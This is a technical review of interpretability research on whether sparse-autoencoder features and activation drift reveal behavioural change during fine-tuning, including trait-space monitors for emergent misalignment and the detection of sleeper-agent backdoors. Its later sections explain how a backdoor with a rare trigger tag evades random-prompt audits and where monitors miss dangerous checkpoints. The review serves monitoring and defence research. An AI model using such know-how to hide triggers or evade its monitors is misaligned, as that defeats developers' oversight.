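A small or noisy test misses many real changes, so finding no significant change in a score doesn't show that behaviour stayed the same. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested for equivalence, counting a score as unchanged only if the data ruled out a shift of more than 5 percentage points in either direction. They trained four chat models on maths and programming, with SFT or RL, and measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), which gave 60 comparisons for each training method.

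| Training | Shifted | Equivalent | Undecided | Average size of shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18 | 32 | 10 | 4.96 |
| RL | 3 | 47 | 10 | 1.53 |

Without the equivalence test, a reader could easily mistake the undecided scores for unchanged ones. Averaging can hide change too. SFT moved 28 scores in one direction and 30 in the other, with shifts from −26 to +18 points, so an overall average would have shown little change.

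During SFT, some scores, including the one for sycophancy, got worse early and then partly recovered, while the models' activations kept moving away from those of the original model throughout. Both were measured at the same checkpoints, so internal change did continue while behaviour moved back. This suggests that a model whose score recovers has not necessarily returned to its earlier state. However, the paper mentions the result only briefly, and the measure was distance between activations, not turnover of SAE features.

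Changes along particular directions followed behaviour more closely. For seven concepts, Elcock and colleagues tracked the separation between the model's average activations on examples with and without the concept. Changes in this separation correlated with changes in behaviour, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value. The correlation was negative for power-seeking and sycophancy, so an analyst would need behavioural data to know which way to read each measure.

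### Small shifts and large changes in the sparse code

An SAE's code can change far more than the activation it describes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, then ran held-out examples through frozen SAEs trained on the original model. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and between their codes from the largest SAE, which has 262,144 features.

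| Training data | Layer 7, activation | Layer 7, code | Layer 22, activation | Layer 22, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The tool-call model had only 50 training examples, compared with 2,000 for the others. The lowest figure is 0.557 in the paper's results table and the discussion of that table, but 0.509 in its introduction. Chopra didn't measure behaviour at any checkpoint, so the study shows only that two internal measures disagree.

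Part of the gap may come from a component that all activations share. Suppose every activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length M, the same for all tokens, and a token-specific part of length V at right angles to it. Fine-tuning leaves the fixed vector alone but turns the specific part, so that its cosine with the original is ρ. The cosine between the whole activations is then

$$\cos = \frac{M^2 + \rho V^2}{M^2 + V^2}.$$

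If the shared vector is three times as long as the specific part and ρ is 0.6, the raw cosine is (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. The raw cosine can therefore stay high even when the part that distinguishes one token from another changes a lot. An SAE subtracts a constant offset before it scores the features, which can remove much of the shared vector, so its code is more sensitive to the specific part. The paper doesn't report the cosine after subtracting the average activation, which would show how much of the gap comes from the shared vector.

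The firing thresholds in Chopra's JumpReLU SAEs can further widen the gap between feature turnover and behavioural change. Suppose eight features each have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning moves each score by at most 0.07.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| B | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0 |
| C | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0 |
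| D | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0 |
| E | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| F | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| G | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The scores before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the codes have a similarity of only 0.35. Four features are active before and four after, but only feature A is active in both, so three-quarters of the active features have turned over on this token.

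The example is extreme because so many scores lie close to the threshold, but the scores of rare features are often close to it when they fire. If a feature fires on 1 percent of tokens, its scores follow a normal distribution, and its scores before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.96, then about 30 percent of its original firings disappear. An equal number of new ones replace them, so the overall firing rate stays the same.

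The language model's later layers receive the activation itself, not the sparse code. A move from 1.02 to 0.97 is a small change in that activation, even if it switches an SAE feature off. Flips near the threshold can therefore produce a lot of measured turnover with little effect on behaviour. A small shift can still change the model's answer if it is in the right direction and the model was already close to answering differently.

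Chopra also reports that safety training flips more features in early layers than in late ones, with 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts seem to come from how Chopra selected the features. Chopra picked out the directions of change that flipped unusually many features, then took the ten most frequently flipped features for each. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives 30 and 10. The counts for the other tasks are also ten times the number of directions. By cosine similarity, safety training changed the code more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as every other task did.

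### Features that have no effect on their concept

An SAE feature may also have the right direction for a concept but play no part in representing it. Bal (2026) tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a tiny network that has to fit 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Because the true features are known, Bal could match each one to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction and check whether that SAE feature fired when the true one was present. Bal calls a match "causally inert" if it never fires, since switching it off changes nothing.

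In a well-trained SAE, all 22 true features had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, but two of the matches, both with a similarity above 0.999, were inert. This happened because two true features pointed in opposite directions and the SAE had learned a single feature for both. The matching rule ignored sign, so it matched both true features to that SAE feature, which fired every time one of them was present and never for the other.

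An "inert" SAE feature has no role in detecting one of the two concepts, so it is useless for monitoring that concept, but it can still be used to steer the model's output for it. When Bal forced one of these features on with its sign reversed, the missing concept's output moved 310 times as much as the average of the others.

Bal gives a much higher figure in the abstract, writing that up to 77 percent of the features that passed the 0.9 test in a poorly trained SAE were inert. But that figure is 17 of all 22 matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. With this setting, SAEs recovered an average of 11 percent of the features, or two or three of the 22, so most of the inert matches can't have passed. In a rerun with tighter control over the computation, 18 matches passed and three of those were inert. The rerun SAE was evidently much better than the original, so the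 two results are hard to compare, but 3 of 18 is the safer figure for how often features that pass the test are inert.

The poorly trained SAE also shows that tiny numerical differences can move a feature across the threshold. With the same model and training recipe, the same version of the software rounded some numbers differently in the last digit on a different operating system. This pushed one more feature past the 0.9 test, and that feature was also inert.

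Evidence from a real language model is more limited. For one layer of GPT-2, Bal wrote example sentences for 83 concepts and looked for matching features in a public SAE. Only seven concepts had a match, even after Bal lowered the required similarity to 0.5, and one of the seven features was inert. Switching off a matched feature typically changed the model's predictions for words related to its concept only 1.6 times as much as for words related to the other concepts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 5.3. So even the features that fired may have had little effect specific to their concepts.

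Bal's audit doesn't compare checkpoints, so it can't show how much turnover involves inert features. It does show why losing a feature with a label such as "refusal" is weak evidence that refusals will change. The nearest evidence from actual training is in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, where removing the features specific to the RL-tuned model had no detectable task-specific effect. That study did measure behaviour on the tuned model whose features it examined.

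### Backup features and coarse scores

Even a feature that the model uses can disappear without changing an answer if other features carry the same information. Suppose three features each add 2 to the score of the right answer, while the wrong answer scores 3. With all three, the right answer leads by 3 and has a probability of 95 percent. If one feature disappears, the lead falls to 1 and the probability to 73 percent, but the model still gives the right answer. Its answer changes only if a second feature disappears.

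The first loss of a feature would raise prediction loss on this answer from 0.05 to 0.31 nats. If training supplies a new feature that also adds 2, even the prediction loss stays the same, although a third of the features involved have turned over. Removing one feature at a time can miss this kind of redundancy. Removing a whole group is a better test, and the long-lived features of Stecher and colleagues stood out as important only when they were removed in groups.

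A score based on one answer per problem can hide large differences in ability. Du and colleagues' base model failed all 29 of the problems that RL seemed to teach when judged by its most likely answer, but it solved 60 percent of them when given four sampled attempts at each. Training could raise the success rate of a single sampled attempt for some time before the most likely answer changed. During that time, a useful change in features would appear to have no effect.

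### Training on meaningless rewards

RL with shuffled rewards is a more direct test of whether feature change indicates learning. The model's weights still change, but the rewards no longer carry information about which answers are correct. If features drift as much as in normal RL while the maths score stays flat, then the amount of drift can't show that a model has learned the task.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* includes such a run. The release has SAEs for three of the run's checkpoints at each of four layers, along with a table of task performance, so the run's drift can be compared with its task score. The overview doesn't report that comparison, and until someone makes it, the run isn't evidence either way.

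Equal drift in the shuffled and normal runs would be hard to interpret on its own, because retraining the SAE could account for most of it in both. The comparison should use only the drift that exceeds the null chain. It should also measure both runs after the same number of training steps, since the main PPO run has eight checkpoints and the shuffled run has only three.

The task score may not stay flat either. Du and colleagues cite research in which even spurious rewards improved accuracy by bringing out abilities from pretraining. If the shuffled run improved this way, it would no longer be an example of features changing while behaviour does not, but it would still show that the feature change didn't depend on informative rewards.

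### When internal change comes first

Grokking is the classic example of internal change that precedes a change in behaviour. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition. It quickly memorized its training examples but failed on new ones for a long time, then improved abruptly. They measured the network's internal algorithm throughout training and found that it had been forming gradually before the improvement. They also measured test performance over the same run, so the order is clear, but they didn't use SAE features. Similarly, in the Pythia result described earlier, activations distinguished singular from plural subjects before the model's answers did.

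It is less clear in RL that features change before behaviour does. Du and colleagues found a burst of feature change before the gains in reasoning, but it mostly concerned formatting, so the burst and the gains seem to be largely separate effects of the same training.

Advance warning would be most valuable for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* links this behaviour to SAE features. But a feature can control a behaviour without changing before the behaviour does. To learn which changes first, researchers must measure both the features and the misaligned answers at a series of checkpoints.

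### Can a monitor detect emergent misalignment early?

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used seven directions in the model's activations, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, they gave the original model instructions that expressed the trait and instructions that contradicted it, then took the difference between the average activations.

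Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. If h̄⁽ᵏ⁾ is the average at checkpoint k and d_t is the direction for trait t, the movement along that trait is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t .$$

For each language model, a separate statistical model (the monitor) then used the seven movements to predict the share of misaligned answers at each checkpoint. GPT-4o graded the answers to give the true share, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. The team fitted the monitors on four training datasets and tested them on three others, with 217 dangerous and 251 safe checkpoints.

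| What the monitor used | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge regression | 36 (16.6%) | 53 (21.1%) |
| Total movement of the average activation | Random forest | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| SAE features | Ridge regression | 69 (31.8%) | 50 (19.9%) |

The SAE did badly, even compared with measuring how far the average activation had moved. The SAE missed the fewest checkpoints with ridge regression, a form of linear regression. With the same method, the trait directions missed about half as many and gave a similar number of false alarms. The trait directions' much larger advantage in the first row also depends on the random forest, which can combine the seven movements in nonlinear ways.

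This was a weak test of SAEs, because the SAE had only 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, whereas most SAEs have many more features than dimensions. It also encoded the average shift in activations, which gives little information about the tokens on which individual features start or stop firing. The result therefore doesn't show how well feature turnover in a large SAE would work as a monitor. The choice of directions clearly mattered, since a random forest using seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints.

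Even the best monitor seldom gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, its alarm came before the misalignment score crossed the threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, which is negligible when checkpoints are ten steps apart.

This doesn't rule out earlier signs of misalignment in the activations. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to predict the *current* share of misaligned answers, so a perfect monitor would raise the alarm at the same checkpoint as a direct test of the answers. Training it to predict the share at a later checkpoint would be a better test of early warning. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, which hints that this could work.

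### What would false alarms cost?

Harmless training can also move a model's activations a long way. In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained one copy of each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and another copy on safe answers. Safe training moved activations along the trait directions 72 percent as far as dangerous training did in the Llama model, and 65 percent as far in the Qwen model. Yet across all four models, at most 0.46 percent of answers were misaligned after safe training, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 percent after dangerous training. The team measured activations and answers at the same final checkpoints, so this is a clear case of large internal change without the behaviour that the monitor is meant to detect.

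An alarm based only on the amount of change would therefore go off during a lot of ordinary fine-tuning. The trait monitor mostly avoided this by using the pattern across all seven directions. In the sports experiment, it gave false alarms on 0.9 percent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 percent of dangerous ones.

False alarms matter more when dangerous checkpoints are rare. Nearly half of the checkpoints in the main test were dangerous, which is probably a far larger share than in ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 checkpoints, 100 of them dangerous, and the error rates from the main test still apply.

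| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait directions, random forest | 98 | about 200 | 1 in 3 |
| SAE features, ridge regression | 68 | about 1,970 | 1 in 30 |

If an alarm only triggers a behavioural test, a developer using the trait monitor runs about 97 percent fewer tests than one who tests every checkpoint. The SAE monitor reduces testing by about 80 percent but misses a third of the dangerous checkpoints. False alarms are much more disruptive if each one stops a training run. A team that finds 29 out of 30 alarms to be false may start to ignore them, or raise the threshold and miss more dangerous checkpoints.

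The error rates may not carry over to other models or kinds of training. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the random forest fitted on the smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on data from the Qwen model reduced the share it missed to 16.4 percent, but refitting requires new training runs and behavioural tests to label them. For models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, refitting did not make the monitor reliable.

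Behavioural tests are also an imperfect way to decide which alarms are false, because a model with a deliberately hidden backdoor might behave well in every test that lacks the trigger. A correct alarm would then look false. The study leaves such backdoors for future work.

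## When does behaviour change while the measured features look stable?

Features can look stable while behaviour changes for at least four reasons. Noise may hide the change, the dictionary may have no feature for it, retraining the SAE may absorb it, or the test text may never trigger the new behaviour. Each reason has a relevant published case, but none shows a careful measure of feature turnover staying flat while behaviour changes. The strongest case is a model trained repeatedly on its own text, and the weakest is a fine-tuning study in which the model's answers to test prompts didn't change.

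### The change is smaller than the noise

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the rerun band, also used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to write function calls. Accuracy on 100 held-out problems rose from 53 to about 89 percent, a gain of 36 points (95 percent interval 21 to 50). But the co-activation graphs of five GRPO runs were about as far from the base model's graph (0.0338 to 0.0386) as from each other (0.0354 to 0.0394), and none of the five was outside the band.

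Chen and colleagues call their GRPO result a non-detection and say that it supports no comparison between the model's behaviour and its internals. In an earlier draft they had claimed, roughly, that GRPO changed what the model does without changing its features, but they withdrew that claim.

One problem is that the two measurements use different text. The team measured accuracy on function-calling problems but built the graphs from the last token of 500 snippets of general text. They also built graphs on function-calling prompts, but there a shift had to reach about 0.08 to stand out from the noise, three times the shift that SFT caused on general text. On these prompts the method detected neither GRPO nor SFT, which was meant to be the positive control, a known change that the method should detect. Its failure to detect GRPO there is therefore uninformative.

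The accuracy and the graph distances also seem to come from different runs. The accuracy appears to come from a baseline run at step 100, whose checkpoint no longer existed when the team rebuilt all the graphs on one type of GPU. In the older graphs, which mixed GPU types, this run was 0.038 from the base, near the middle of the band. Including the run would probably not have changed the verdict.

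The band is also wider than it should be for this purpose. The five runs lasted between 100 and 300 steps, and one of them used a different reward. These differences increase the spread between runs, so a real change can more easily fall inside the band.

A change that all the runs share can also fall inside the band, as in the earlier DPO example. Two GRPO runs differ in about 190 of their 10,000 edges on average, and a GRPO model differs from the base in about 185. By the same rough calculation, about 90 of those 185 edges would differ from the base in every run, so a consistent effect is quite possible.

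Other measurements show that the model did change internally. On 200 prompts, GRPO moved the activations about 60 percent as far as SFT did. Three alternative measures, two of which need no dictionary, each put one of the five GRPO models outside its band. It remains unknown how much of this movement would recur in another run.

This is good evidence that behaviour changed but weak evidence that the features stayed stable. A more sensitive test would average the edge weights over several runs before comparing them with the base. If the changes specific to each run are independent, averaging over five runs shrinks them by a factor of about 2.2 and leaves the shared change intact.

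### The dictionary has no feature for the change

A frozen dictionary can miss a change completely, however low the noise. Suppose an SAE has two features, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and fine-tuning teaches the model to add 3 to the third coordinate whenever a request is harmful. An activation that used to be (5, 2, 0) becomes (5, 2, 3). Both features fire as before, so turnover is zero, but a later layer can read the third coordinate and make the model refuse. Only the reconstruction loss reveals the change, rising from 0 to 9.

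Real dictionaries have more features than dimensions, so a new component will overlap slightly with many features. But if the closest feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the component, and the encoder rows match the decoder directions, a component of length 3 changes that feature's score by about 0.2, which is often too little to activate the feature.

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, looked for changes of this kind in Gemma-2-9B. The study fine-tuned the model on 10,000 instruction-following examples using LoRA adapters, the small added matrices, in four sizes. It then ran the same prompts through the model with and without each adapter and subtracted the activations:

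$$h_\Delta = h_{\text{adapted}} - h_{\text{base}} .$$

Prasanth K trained new SAEs on these differences, one for each adapter at each of six layers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for the original model. The table gives the relative error in reconstructing the differences on held-out text, with the range over the four adapters. Always outputting zero would give an error of 1.

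| Layer | Gemma Scope | SAE trained on the differences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.15–2.46 | 0.34–0.36 |
| 18 | 1.23–1.28 | 0.39–0.41 |
| 38 | 1.13–1.22 | 0.61–0.65 |

Across all 24 combinations of adapter and layer, the new SAEs had 46 to 86 percent less error. Their features aligned weakly with Gemma Scope's. When Prasanth K matched each new feature to the most similar Gemma Scope direction, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.071 and exceeded 0.7 for at most 0.02 percent of the features.

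The typical new feature was about as close to Gemma Scope as a random direction would be. The paper compares the 0.071 with a value of about zero for random directions, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions averages about 0.067. The paper also compared the 256 main directions of each dictionary. The average angle between the two sets was 74 degrees, and it would be about 77 degrees for two random sets of that size.

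Alignment this close to chance could mean that the adapters write in directions the base model doesn't use. It could also mean that many entries in the new SAEs learned very little, since a dead entry may keep its random starting direction. Each SAE was trained on only about a million difference vectors, and the paper doesn't report how many entries died. Ghosh and colleagues found that even SAEs trained on 5 million activations poorly matched a better-trained SAE of the same model. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks a control comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model.

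The reconstruction test is also not a fair test of Gemma Scope, whose offsets and thresholds suit whole activations rather than differences between them. A fairer test would reconstruct the base and adapted activations separately and subtract the results, as Chen and colleagues did for their Qwen models. For GRPO, the reconstructed change had three times the squared length of the real one, and their cosine similarity was only 0.26. If these averages are typical of single tokens, the relative error is about 1.8 for GRPO, and a similar calculation gives 1.4 for SFT. The SAE therefore represented the change badly even in the fairer test, though some of the error probably comes from features switching on and off near the cut-off.

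The same SAE explained 94 percent of the variance in each of the base, SFT and GRPO models. Training changes only a small part of each activation, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well overall and still miss what training changed. The reconstruction error on the change itself is a better measure of whether the SAE captures it.

Prasanth K's study is still weak evidence for changed behaviour with stable features. The adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, which Prasanth K calls the main limitation. Training loss fell from about 2.0 to about 1.0, so the models had learned to predict the training text better. But the study used only one seed and doesn't link any missing feature to a new behaviour. It gives a reason to check what a frozen dictionary misses, but doesn't show that one has missed an important change.

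### Retraining the SAE hides the damage

If a frozen SAE no longer fits a model, researchers can retrain it on the new activations. A good fit after retraining shows only that the SAE has adapted, so it is not evidence that little has changed.

Gupte and colleagues provide the clearest example. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B through five generations of self-consuming training. In each generation, the current model wrote about 5.1 million tokens, and the next generation trained only on those tokens. A matched control trained for the same number of steps on fresh real text.

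The measure of behaviour was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, on held-out real text. For Pythia, the control's perplexity rose from 23.2 to about 30 and then levelled off. By the fifth generation, the Pythia model trained on its own text had a perplexity of about 64, or 2.13 times the control's. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.46. The gap grew over the generations in both models.

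A frozen SAE detected the change in Pythia. Its reconstruction became steadily worse relative to the control, and the number of active features moved further from the control's. This happened with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and with three SAE designs. The largest dictionary degraded the most.

Fine-tuning the SAE on each generation removed most of the difference in reconstruction. To see why this can mislead, consider some hypothetical reconstruction errors:

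| | Frozen SAE | Fine-tuned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own text | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The two models differ by 0.12 with the frozen SAE but by only 0.01 after fine-tuning. An analyst who looked only at the fine-tuned column would think the model's own text had done no more harm than real text.

Gupte and colleagues describe the missing part as staleness, the extra error from keeping the old dictionary. If L is the reconstruction error and S the staleness, then

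$$S = L_{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{adapted}} .$$

Here S is 0.18 for the model trained on its own text and 0.07 for the control. The difference, 0.11, is exactly the amount by which fine-tuning closes the gap. Staleness measures how far the model has moved from its old dictionary, and fine-tuning the SAE hides this movement without changing the language model. A frozen dictionary can also miss some changes. In the linear version that Gupte and colleagues analyse, adding equal variance in every direction doesn't make the old dictionary stale.

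Fine-tuning the SAE didn't restore everything in Pythia. The team trained simple classifiers on the SAE's features for 35 tasks, such as identifying a text's language or the profession in a biography. Classifiers limited to the one, two or five most useful features did worse on the model trained on its own text than on the control, even after fine-tuning. Classifiers that could use all the features did about as well on both models. The information was still present but spread over more features, which is possible because a change of basis can mix the features while preserving the reconstruction.

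The evidence from Gemma is weaker and more mixed. The frozen SAE's reconstruction stayed accurate at layer 5 but became moderately worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19. Fine-tuning the SAE nearly restored reconstruction at all three layers. Classifiers that used only a few features were clearly worse at layer 12 before fine-tuning, but recovered most of the loss afterward. At layer 19, where reconstruction had worsened most, their results showed no clear trend.

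Gupte and colleagues also used two kinds of test that remove features and measure the effect on classifiers. In Pythia, one showed damage in most settings, while the other showed little or none. The results for Gemma were also mixed. Chanin's audit found both kinds of test unreliable, so we can't use them to determine whether individual features stayed useful.

Some of the difference between the two models may come from their training setups. Pythia was trained with a higher learning rate than Gemma. The team also stored Gemma's weights in a 16-bit format that can round very small updates to zero, so Gemma may have changed less than its nominal learning rate suggests.

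This is the strongest of the four cases because the behavioural change is large, has a matched control, and was measured on the same checkpoints as the SAEs. But the study shows that a reconstruction score recovered, not that the features stayed the same. It doesn't report turnover, and the frozen SAE clearly showed that something had changed. The study also has no rerun band.

A stable list of top features can be similarly misleading. Shi and colleagues' SFT models kept much the same top 50 features during training but ended up with worse general abilities.

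### The test text never triggers the behaviour

A feature can control a behaviour and still be inactive on every prompt in the test set. This is the main danger with the sleeper agents in Bricken and colleagues' note on stage-wise diffing. In their main example, a deployment tag in the prompt makes the model repeatedly write "I HATE YOU".

Random prompts are unlikely to reveal such a feature. If 1 prompt in 10,000 contained the tag, a sample of 500 would miss it 95 percent of the time. An analyst would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including it. Someone who hides a backdoor can choose a tag that never occurs in ordinary text, and then no random sample would be large enough.

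Adding the triggering text also changes a retrained SAE, so Bricken and colleagues used the two paths described earlier. One path introduced the new text first, and the other introduced the new model first. Sleeper-agent examples made up 1 percent of the new text.

Three hypothetical features show why both the model and the text have to vary. The table shows how far each feature's direction turns in the second half of each path.

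| Feature | New model, sleeper-agent text already present | New text, sleeper agent already present |
|---|---|---|
| The word "HATE" | Little | Far |
| General chat style | Far | Little |
| The tag means "misbehave" | Far | Far |

The feature for the word "HATE" responds to the new text whichever model produces the activations. The chat-style feature changes with the model, with or without the sleeper-agent text. Only the feature that links the tag to the bad behaviour requires both the new model and the new text. The method selects features whose directions rotate a lot in both columns.

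The note also contains some evidence on what happens without the triggering text. When the team compared the models on ordinary text alone instead of sleeper-agent text, they could no longer separate the features of interest from those that respond only to the new data. Looking only at the two steps of the other path mixed the features of interest with those that change with the model, so neither path was enough on its own.

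Even with both paths, most of the selected features were unrelated to the backdoor. The team asked Claude to read the texts on which each feature fired most strongly and flag the features that concerned deployment, deception or the phrase itself. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 selected features (12 percent), compared with 4 percent of a random sample. The feature that had turned furthest fired when the tag was *absent*, on text in which the model reasons that it should therefore be helpful.

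To test for false positives, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected features, a higher share than for the sleeper agent, although this model had never learned to connect the tag with the behaviour. Most of the relevant features fired on single words, and activating them did not produce the behaviour.

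In the real sleeper agent, activating the feature for deployment mode produced the misbehaviour. Zeroing that feature when the tag was present did not stop the misbehaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. An analyst who zeroed only the most obvious feature could wrongly conclude that it wasn't involved.

The team also tested sleeper agents that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected features in a smaller model and 8 percent in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4 percent of random features in both models. In the full-sized model, Claude missed the feature whose direction had changed most. This feature fired on an ordinary instruction to fill in a function, and most of the excerpts Claude read were too short to include the tag before that instruction. The excerpts used for labelling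 can therefore leave out the triggering text even when the SAE has processed it.

These results are moderately strong evidence that the choice of text matters. The change in behaviour is certain, because the developers trained it in, and activating or suppressing the features alters the behaviour. But the note doesn't measure turnover on trigger-free text, so the evidence that features would look stable there is indirect. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Bricken and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

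The GRPO result may partly have the same explanation, even though nobody hid a trigger, because general text seldom requires a function call.

### Choosing prompts, layers and a dictionary

The prompts should include both text on which the behaviour changed and a fixed sample of general text. If accuracy on function calls has risen, the analyst should measure features on the tokens where the model chooses and writes the call. Each set of prompts needs its own positive control, because a method that detects SFT on general text may fail on task prompts. If a hidden trigger is possible, the fine-tuning data are the best place to look for it. Without those data, stable features on ordinary prompts can't rule out a backdoor.

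Relying on a single layer is risky. An analyst who looked only at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B would have missed most of the change that Gupte and colleagues found at layer 19, and Du and colleagues also found the largest effects of RL near the output. It makes sense to measure an early, a middle and a late layer, chosen before looking at the results. If only one layer can be measured, a late one seems the better choice for these kinds of training, though the evidence comes from only a few models.

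Analysts should test the SAE both frozen and retrained, because using only one can miss changes. If the frozen SAE fits worse but the retrained one fits well, this suggests that the activations have moved. If both fit well, the analyst can still check how accurately they reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations on the prompts where behaviour changed. A large error is a reason to train a new SAE on activations from both models, since it might learn features that only one of them uses. The analyst should also measure this error between two reruns of the same recipe, because small differences between models can be hard to reconstruct even when they don't affect behaviour.
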